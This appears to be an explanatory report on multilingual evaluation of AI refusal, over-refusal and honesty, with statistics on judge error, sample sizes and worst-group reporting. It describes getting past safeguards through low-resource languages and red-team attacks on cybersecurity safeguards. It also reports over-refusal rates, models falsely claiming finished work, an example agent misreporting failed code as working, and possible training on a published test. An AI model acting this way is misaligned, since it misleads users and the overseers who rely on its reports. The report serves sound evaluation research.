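| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
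| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but then add related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Under its strict grading, Anthropic counted many of these answers as failures.

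### What a pooled rate can hide

A pooled figure does put a limit on how badly a model can do in any one language. If each of the seven languages has the same number of prompts, the pooled failure rate is the average of the seven separate rates, $f_1, \dots, f_7$. None of them can be negative, so for any language $L$

$$f_L \le 7 \times f_{\text{pooled}}$$

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's pooled failure rate across these seven languages was 0.47%, so the rate in the worst language could be at most 3.3%, which rules out a large gap. A large gap is still possible on the API, where the pooled rate was 5.33% and the rate in one language could be as high as 37%. A less extreme possibility is a rate of 2% in six languages and 25% in the seventh.

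The over-refusal figure for the API is the most informative, because a pooled rate of 0% means that the model refused no harmless requests in any of the seven languages. Similarly, Opus 5's pooled score of 100% on harmful requests about child safety means that it had no failures in any language tested.

Neither these limits nor the margin of error (0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 on the API) applies to languages outside the test, such as Hausa. The margin of error reflects only chance variation in the results.

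The difference between the API and claude.ai may matter more to speakers of low-resource languages than it appears from the pooled figures. The instructions on claude.ai eliminated about nine-tenths of Fable 5.1's failures, but a company that builds a Yoruba health service on the API has to write its own instructions. Even on claude.ai, the instructions might work less well in Yoruba than in the seven languages tested. Both should be somewhat safer in practice than in the tests, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional monitoring it uses in its products.

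Anthropic's summaries of its newer models add little about individual languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarizes safety results for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 but does not give refusal or honesty figures by language.

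The same imbalance exists for programming languages. The Fable 5.1 card includes SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests coding ability in several programming languages. For harmful coding requests, Anthropic reports a single refusal rate per model, such as 84.3% for Haiku 5.5, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. The test has only 61 harmful requests, each repeated ten times. A breakdown by programming language would not be very informative, because an even split across ten languages would leave about six requests in each.

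Developers sometimes let one set of safety results stand in for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 system card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro because both use the same underlying model. That argument is much weaker across languages, since GPT-4o mini hardly ever refused in Yoruba despite being the same model as in English.

### Honesty tests outside English

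Anthropic's behavioral audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions in which another model set up situations and probed its behavior. A judge model scored the transcripts for problems such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the contents of a file. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than its earlier models.

Anthropic lists language as one of the audit's blind spots because most sessions are in English, so problems that are more common in other languages get too little weight. Suppose a model makes false claims in 2% of English sessions and 12% of sessions in other languages, and 95% of sessions are in English. The overall rate would be 2.5%, close to the English rate.

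Anthropic's main test of invented facts, AA-Omniscience, was also written in English, but in April 2026 the company tested factual honesty in other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview measures multilingual factual hallucinations with a test called ECLeKTic. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and each question is translated into the other 11.

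A model that answers correctly in the original language but not in translation has learned the fact but can't use it in the second language. ECLeKTic therefore tests whether a model treats the same fact in two languages as one fact or two, a question that the theory of fabrication leaves open. A correct answer in Korean doesn't always prove that the knowledge carried over, because a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere on the Korean web.

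The net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones as in AA-Omniscience, can show whether a model that loses access to a fact admits it or guesses. In this invented example, two models know equally much in the original language and lose the same amount in translation:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, original language | 70% | 20% | 10% | 50 |
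| Model A, translated | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10 |
| Model B, translated | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30 |

Model A gives a wrong answer for every fact it loses, while Model B says "I don't know". They have the same accuracy but different net scores.

ECLeKTic covers 12 languages but omits those with the least data, where knowledge from English would be most valuable. A good result would suggest that knowledge transfers between well-documented languages, but it would not show that a model can use its English knowledge in Igbo, or that it abstains when it can't.

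Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, so most people could not use the model it tested. Fable 5.1 is generally available, but the honesty chapter of its September card has no section on multilingual hallucination. The chapter covers factual questions, pressure to make false statements, bias towards other copies of Claude, and copying of answers.

### Accuracy relative to English

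Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation for developers, does give separate results for individual languages. It reports accuracy on Global MMLU as a percentage of the same model's accuracy in English. The models include Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are some of the 15 languages listed:

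| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The strongest model has almost closed the knowledge gap, at least on this test. Haiku 5.5's shortfall in Yoruba is nearly nine times as large as Fable 5.2's. Anthropic offers Haiku for high-volume work, so a Yoruba speaker using an inexpensive service may get a much weaker model than the one at the top of the table.

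Relative accuracy can also make the increase in errors look small. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the questions right in English, a relative score of 87% would mean it got 78.3% right in Yoruba. Its error rate would more than double, from 10% in English to 21.7% in Yoruba.

These figures don't measure how confident a model was or whether it would have admitted that it didn't know, so they are not evidence about honesty. Anthropic also excluded questions that the model left unanswered or that safety filters blocked, which could have provided some evidence about abstention and over-refusal. These exclusions make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. Counting them would have little effect on Haiku's result in Yoruba but could matter for Fable 5.2's. If 1.7% of the Yoruba questions were excluded and none of the English ones, counting the exclusions as wrong would lower Fable 5.2's relative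 score from 98.5% to 96.8%, roughly doubling its shortfall.

The scores also come from the highest setting for reasoning effort, which many users won't choose. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's native script, so someone who types Hindi in Latin letters may get worse results than the table shows.

Fable 5.2's high accuracy in Yoruba makes the missing refusal results more important. The model evidently understands Yoruba well enough to answer difficult questions, so if refusals did not carry over to the language, poor comprehension would no longer hide the problem.

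### Testing for severe risks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, discussed multilingual testing for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, in a July 2026 brief. An average across languages summarizes these risks poorly, because someone seeking dangerous help can choose the language where a model's safeguards are weakest and translate the answer. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, for example, trying several low-resource languages got past its safeguards much more often than using any single one.

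For these risks, Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, separate systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Classifiers also need testing in each language, since one that works well in English may miss the same request in Amharic. A model that refuses reliably in a language could make up for a weak classifier there, and vice versa, so testing only one would not show how safe the whole system is.

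Outside testers examined Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 200 harmful or potentially harmful questions, and got useful information on only two. Anthropic doesn't say which languages the testers used. If they used only English, the results are strong evidence about English but much weaker evidence about Swahili or Yoruba, in which the model is now nearly as capable as in English.

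### Conversations in deployed use

Records of real conversations show what people ask and how a model responds, whereas tests use prompts that researchers chose. In 2026, Anthropic analyzed more than 300,000 conversations in 20 languages to see how Claude's answers varied in the values they expressed, including rigor, deference to the user and flagging uncertainty.

An analysis of this kind can find differences between languages, but it can't easily show that language caused them. Users and tasks differ too. Suppose a model flags uncertainty in 10% of programming answers and 50% of medical answers, whatever the language:

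| | Programming questions | Medical questions | Answers that flag uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Language B | 20% | 80% | 42% |

The model looks more than twice as cautious in Language B, even though it treats the same kind of question identically in both languages. Comparing only medical questions would remove this gap. But speakers of Language A might mostly ask about colds and speakers of Language B about rare diseases, and no list of topics is detailed enough to capture every such difference.

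People also choose which language to use. A bilingual programmer in Lagos might write to a chatbot in English about work and in Yoruba about family. Someone who gets poor answers in Yoruba may switch to English permanently. The remaining Yoruba conversations would then contain a disproportionate number of requests the model handles well.

Deference is also hard to compare across languages because some require polite forms that have no English equivalent, and a user's own formality can change how a model replies. An analysis of hundreds of thousands of conversations almost certainly needs a model to label them, and that model might mislabel ordinary politeness in Japanese as deference. Hedges are hard to compare too, since even native speakers of the same language can disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses.

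A model should express more doubt in languages where it is wrong more often, so a difference in how often it flags uncertainty doesn't show which language it is more honest in. To check whether the model's doubt matches its error rate, researchers need to know which answers were right, and they rarely know that for real conversations.

Real conversations include informal language, mixed languages and questions that only make sense locally, all of which translated tests often miss. They are much less useful for finding rare failures. If Anthropic's 300,000 conversations were divided equally among the 20 languages, each would have 15,000. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 conversations would appear only once or twice per language, too rarely to tell whether it was more common in one language than another.

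## How to test coverage

There is little official guidance on testing whether safety and honesty carry over between languages. Consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about its 2026 draft. The government institutes behind the ten-language joint exercise are now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover refusal testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise from the network after July 2025.

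The closest thing to a guide comes from industry. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with severe risks such as biological weapons, but most of its advice applies to ordinary refusal tests too. Combined with fixes for the problems in earlier studies, it suggests eight steps:

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
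| 1. List the behaviors and groups, and sample rare groups on purpose | Rare languages vanish from the test |
| 2. Write parallel items, have native speakers check them, and add local ones | Translation errors look like safety gaps |
| 3. Test comprehension separately | Confusion counts as safety |
| 4. Pair harmful requests with harmless ones | Refusing everything counts as safety |
| 5. Score facts as right, wrong or abstained, and record confidence | Ignorance looks like dishonesty |
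| 6. Check packages, compile and run code, and compare the outcome with the model's report | Broken programs pass as finished work |
| 7. Validate the judge in each language | Grading errors hide gaps or create them |
| 8. Report each group and the worst group | A good average hides a failure |

A group here is a human language, a programming language or a technical field.

### Choosing languages that can stand in for others

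Testers can start with usage records, but a random sample will contain few or no examples of rare languages and fields. If one conversation in 10,000 is in Igala, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Testers therefore have to set a fixed number of test items for each language and field, however rare it is in the records.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and found almost no safety tests for low-resource languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three, mostly translation and classification.

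Nobody can test all 7,000 or so spoken languages, so a sample has to stand in for the rest. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes three properties of a good sample: variety (how many categories it has), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how much they differ). For *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), the developers looked for languages that each made up less than 0.05% of a large web collection, and spread their choice over language families, scripts and regions. The 19 languages in their published list have plenty of variety and disparity but are poorly balanced by region. Nine are from South Asia and only one, Amharic, is from Africa, so a model could do badly in languages throughout West Africa without the test showing it.

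The amount of data is not enough to sort languages into categories for testing. Qwen3 8B failed on far more harmful requests in Swahili than in Javanese, although both are low-resource. It is also worth recording whether a language has a well-resourced relative, as Belarusian has in Russian, and how well the model understands the language being tested. Close relatives are the most plausible stand-ins for each other. Zulu and Xhosa, for example, had similar rates of harmful answers in Marx and Dunaiski's conversations with human testers, though the results varied a lot between testers.

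When testers use one language to represent a category, they can check that choice by predicting the result for a second language in the category before testing it. If Zulu is supposed to represent Xhosa and their results differ by more than chance would explain, the category needs splitting.

Testing a random sample gives a more formal guarantee, but a weak one. If a developer draws ten of 100 rare languages at random and the model passes in all ten, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model fails in at most 24 of the 100. Hand-picked languages don't support even that conclusion, because developers may pick the ones they have good data for.

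The Frontier Model Forum suggests thorough tests in priority languages, basic tests in others, and a minimum safety check in low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages when testing for deliberate attacks, which can come in any language, and testing the model separately from the finished product. If the product passes but the model fails, the product's filters are probably the reason.

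The same approach works for programming languages. A reasonable set might include Python, Rust, R, Racket and Gleam, whose public repositories range in number from millions to a few thousand. For technical fields, a tester can pair a well-known subject with an obscure one in the same profession and have specialists match the questions for difficulty.

### Writing requests that mean the same thing

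A tester needs to decide who the imagined user is before translating anything. In the joint exercise, Canada's team wrote for Hong Kong readers, using traditional characters and local names for celebrities. Machine translation still kept mixing in Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. Vij and colleagues told translators to leave people's names unchanged. This keeps the versions parallel, but it put Western names into Farsi sentences, where they caused problems. Replacing them with equally ordinary local names would be better.

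A harmful request can lose its harmful intent in translation, and a harmless answer to it then looks like good behavior, as *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) warns. To catch this, it helps if one native speaker translates the request and another, who hasn't seen the English, describes what it asks for and how harmful it sounds. If the description doesn't match the English, the item needs rewriting.

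Machine-translated test items may be good enough for comparing models. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested models on machine-translated items in Spanish and Basque and on versions that professional translators had corrected. The choice of version made no systematic difference to how the models compared with one another. But these were models that grade text, and the study used a translation model specialized in Basque. Few low-resource languages have a specialized translation model. A safety test also has to measure accurately how often a behavior occurs, not only how models compare.

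Parallel items still can't cover harms that exist only in one place. For the Aya Red Teaming dataset, paid native speakers of eight languages wrote their own harmful prompts, translated them into English, and labeled each harm as "global" or "local". With these labels, a tester can compare results on global harms across languages and separately measure how well a model handles local harms, which have no English baseline.

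### Comprehension and harmless twins

A low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model didn't understand the requests, so a test needs to measure comprehension separately. A tester can give the model a request in a fresh conversation, ask what the person wants, and have a bilingual reader mark the reply. It helps to use harmless requests that are about as difficult as the harmful ones, because a model might decline to restate a harmful request even if it understood it.

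Ready-made grammar tests take less work but are cruder. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses one covering 101 languages that checks whether a model ranks a correct sentence above a nearly identical incorrect one. A model could pass this test and still fail to recognize the Yoruba word for a weapon. The paper also cites evidence that models do better when the instructions are in English, which makes it hard to separate skill at the task from understanding of the language. Instructions should therefore be in the language being tested, as a real user would write them.

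Graders also need a label for answers that are neither safe nor harmful. The joint exercise added "N.A." for these partway through, and Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for nonsense, irrelevant answers and mixed languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the network's next exercise, which used a wider set of labels.

A test should also pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has similar wording. The gap between the two refusal rates shows how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, refused harmful requests in Yoruba only slightly more often than harmless ones.

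### Facts, confidence and code

For factual questions, a test should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and record the model's confidence in each answer. Some questions should be about things that don't exist, such as an invented village or drug. The only good response to these is to abstain or point out the problem.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with confidence between 60% and 80%, and a tester sorts them into ten groups of ten. Chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of about 11 or 12 percentage points. With 1,000 questions in ten equal groups, it would be about 4 points. If English has 1,000 questions and Igbo has 100, the model will look worse calibrated in Igbo even if it isn't. The simplest fix is to use the same number of questions in both languages.

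Some useful checks on confidence need no answer key, which helps in languages where few people can write one. Xia and colleagues propose asking the same question in different words and checking that confidence stays the same if the answer does. They also propose checking that confidence changes when several attempts produce answers with different meanings. In their simulation, a method that based confidence only on the question's difficulty, not the answer, had a calibration error near zero and an AUROC of 83%, but failed the second check completely. These checks require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, which Xia and colleagues did with a model. In Igbo, a native speaker would need to check the model's decisions.

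Code allows firmer checks. A tester can look up each package in its registry, compile the program and run it against tests that the model hasn't seen. The honesty measurement comes from comparing the result with what the model told the user. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in each of two languages:

| | Python | Racket |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 90 | 40 |
| Programs that fail | 10 | 60 |
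| Failures that the agent reports as working | 2 | 30 |
| Share of failures misreported | 20% | 50% |

The drop from 90 working programs to 40 is a loss of ability, while the rise in the share of failures misreported, from 20% to 50%, is a loss of honesty. The raw number of misreported failures also matters to users, but it would rise in Racket even if the agent were equally honest in both languages, because it fails more often there.

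### How many prompts each language needs

A perfect result on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ independent prompts, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model doesn't fail on any of 300 prompts in a language, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in that language is about 1%. With 14 prompts per language, the number in Faruna's test, the limit is 19%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Pooling twenty languages with 300 prompts each and no failures lowers the limit on the average rate to 0.05%, but the limit for any one language is still about 1%.

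Comparing two languages usually takes more prompts. For a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each language needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Harmless response rates to tell apart | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| 99% and 85% | 55 |
| 99% and 95% | 280 |
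| 99% and 97% | 765 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,300 |

A difference of two percentage points, from 1% to 3%, means three times as many harmful answers. Tests in other areas of language technology have also had too few examples to detect small differences reliably. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated that a typical machine-translation test of 2,000 examples had only about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point improvement on a standard quality score.

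The formula assumes that the prompts in the two languages are unrelated. Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number needed, because each item can be compared across languages. If every request that gets a harmful answer in English also gets one in the other language, about 390 pairs are enough to tell 99% from 97%. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. Nobody knows the overlap in advance, so it is safer to plan for 765 pairs.

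### When a judge misses more harm in one language

Human graders can't read every answer in a large test, so most testers use a model as the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used one. In 23 of them, the judge was checked against human grades or known answers in at least one language, but often not in the languages where errors were most likely. One paper built a judge for five languages and checked it only in English. Eight papers reported no such check, including three that graded answers in low-resource languages.

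Two kinds of error matter. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it correctly passes. If the true rate of harmful answers is $\theta$, the judge will report

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose the judge is good at spotting harm in English but misses much of it in Yoruba:

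| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 5% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Rate the judge reports | 6.4% | 6.6% |

The model gives 60% more harmful answers in Yoruba than in the other language tested, but the judge's scores show no difference between the two. Testing more prompts would make the measurement more precise without correcting the judge's error.

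Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It rearranges the equation above:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For Yoruba, this gives (0.0664 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 8%, the true rate. But the correction needs the judge's error rates in Yoruba. With the English sensitivity of 90%, the result would be 5.3%, and most of the gap would still be missing.

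The correction is unreliable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the other numbers. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In one comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected estimates had margins that covered at least three-quarters of the possible range.

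J can also change with the model that wrote the answers. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the same judge graded biology answers from two models, and J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident result in the wrong direction, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero before sharing a correction. The same check makes sense across languages.

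### Spending human effort well

To measure a judge's errors, native speakers have to grade some of the same answers. They should not see the judge's verdicts first, as the annotators in the joint exercise did. The answers can be chosen as in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, which drew 100 items from each of three resource levels, with equal numbers from four bands of the judge's scores. A purely random sample would have consisted mostly of easy, high-scoring items. If 8% of all answers are harmful, a random sample needs about 625 answers to contain 50 harmful ones.

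The correction isn't always the best use of the graders' time. Take the Yoruba example again, with 1,000 answers and enough money for people to read 250:

| What people read | Approximate 95% margin around 8% |
|---|---|
| 50 known harmful and 200 known harmless answers, to correct the judge | ±4.5 points |
| 250 answers at random, ignoring the judge | ±3.4 points |
| All 66 answers the judge flagged and 184 of the rest at random | ±2.8 points |

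In the last method, people check the answers the judge flagged to remove false alarms, then check a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful answers it missed. Suppose the judge flags 66 of 1,000 answers. If people find 48 harmful answers among those 66 and 6 more in a sample of 184 from the other 934, the estimate is 48 + 6 × 934/184, or about 78 harmful answers in 1,000. This works better than the formula because it uses labels for the model's own answers in that language.

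The formula is more useful when a developer applies the same judge to many versions of a model without new human grading each time. This only works if the judge's error rates stay the same, so the developer still needs to recheck them occasionally. With a better judge, such as the English one in the example, the formula does about as well as reading 250 random answers. Labels on harmless answers are especially important when harm is rare, because they are used to estimate the judge's specificity, and even a small error in that estimate has a large effect when it applies to almost all the answers.

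Zubiaga and colleagues found that judge models did better when the instructions and scoring rules stayed in English while the answers were in Spanish or Basque. In tests with English rules, models trained with English rules reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for models trained with translated rules. The study measured general quality, not harm, so a tester should try both English and translated rules on a small sample. The network's later exercise used two judge models. Answers on which the judges disagree are good candidates for human review, but agreement doesn't guarantee a correct grade, since both may miss the same problems in a language that neither handles well.

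### Repeated tries

Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single try can miss a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a user who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of getting one. Evaluators should state whether their failure rate is an average over tries or the share of prompts that failed at least once. The average measures how often an ordinary user will see a failure, while the share is closer to how often a persistent attacker can get one.

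The joint exercise used one run for its main refusal results, after three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar totals. Similar totals don't show that the same prompts failed each time, or that results in Swahili or Telugu would be as stable. For the cybersecurity part of the same project, the testers made ten attempts at every item, according to International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

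Repeating a prompt gives less information than adding a new one, because tries at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With ten tries at each of 300 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between tries at the same prompt, the 3,000 tries estimate the average about as precisely as single tries at 545 separate prompts. It is usually better to run each prompt three to five times and use the rest of the budget for new prompts.

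### Test questions that the model has already seen

A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the questions. Translating the test doesn't solve this, since a model that has seen the English version can do better on the translation too. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in seven recent models by comparing their scores on original and reworded questions. They found such signs in 45.5% of the combinations of model and language for MGSM, an older set of mathematics problems, and in 1.7% for Global MMLU, the newer knowledge test that Anthropic uses.

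Low figures for rare languages may be misleading, because the checks depend on a model's language skills. One method tests whether a model has seen a question before by asking it to pick the original from among altered copies. In Amharic, the copies differed from the original by as little as 5.8%, compared with 48.1% for one English test. The copies were sometimes so similar that a model could fail to recognize a question it had seen many times.

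A more dependable check is to have the same native speakers write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the published and new sets. If a model refuses 95% of the published harmful requests in Hausa but 70% of the new ones, its developer may have trained it on the published set. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some test items private and replacing them regularly. It also points out that private items can leak through translators, translation services and annotation platforms, so a careful tester wouldn't paste them into a public translation tool.

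### Reporting the worst group

Averages hide the failures that coverage testing is supposed to find. If a model has a harmless response rate of 99% in six languages and 85% in a seventh, the average is 97%, even though the model gives harmful answers 15 times as often in the seventh language as in the others. Weighting by use hides the problem even more. If the seventh language accounts for 1% of conversations, the weighted average is 98.9%.

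The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by how testers obtained the answers, rather than as a single overall score. It also recommends reporting how often graders disagreed. But Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only four of 23 recent model releases reported any multilingual safety results.

A minimal report for two languages could look like this, with invented results:

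| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmful answers, checked by people (95% range) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0%) | 3.0% (2.0–4.4%) |
| Unusable answers | 1% | 22% |
| Requests understood | 99% | 75% |
| Harmless twins refused | 3% | 14% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |

Evaluators should interpret the worst group's result cautiously, because if they test enough languages, one will look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% in all 20 languages tested, with 100 prompts in each. There is a 73% chance that at least one language will show a rate of 9% or more. Evaluators should therefore retest the worst few languages with new prompts and publish both results. If the model does badly in the same language both times, the problem is probably real.

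Statistical models can help estimate results for small groups by using data from all the languages and questions. NIST tested this approach on results from 22 models, including a short version of Global MMLU, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Such models can also pull an unusual group's estimate towards the average, which is a problem when that group is the one that matters. The raw counts should therefore appear next to the adjusted figures.

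### Keeping the cost down

A full test with 765 harmful prompts in each of 50 languages would produce 38,250 answers, and the harmless twins would double that. A developer could instead test in two stages, first using 55 prompts per language, enough to have a good chance of noticing a drop from 99% to 85%, and then running the full test in the ten languages that look worst. That takes 10,400 harmful prompts, about a quarter as many. The short test would often miss a drop to 95%, so a few languages that passed it should also get the full test.

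Human grading is manageable: at two minutes per answer, reading 250 answers in each of ten languages takes about 83 hours. Finding qualified graders is harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that graders for severe risks need both native fluency and expertise in the subject, and few people can judge a chemistry answer in Hausa.

Writing good prompts also takes time and skill, so it makes sense to reserve it for the languages where it helps most. The Aya Evaluation Suite, a general quality test described by Peppin and colleagues, has 250 human-written prompts in each of seven languages and 200 machine-translated prompts in each of 101. A safety test could likewise use translated prompts in the first stage and locally written ones for the languages that go on to the second. The first stage should also include some locally written prompts, because a model can handle every translated request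 well and still miss a harm that only local people would recognize.
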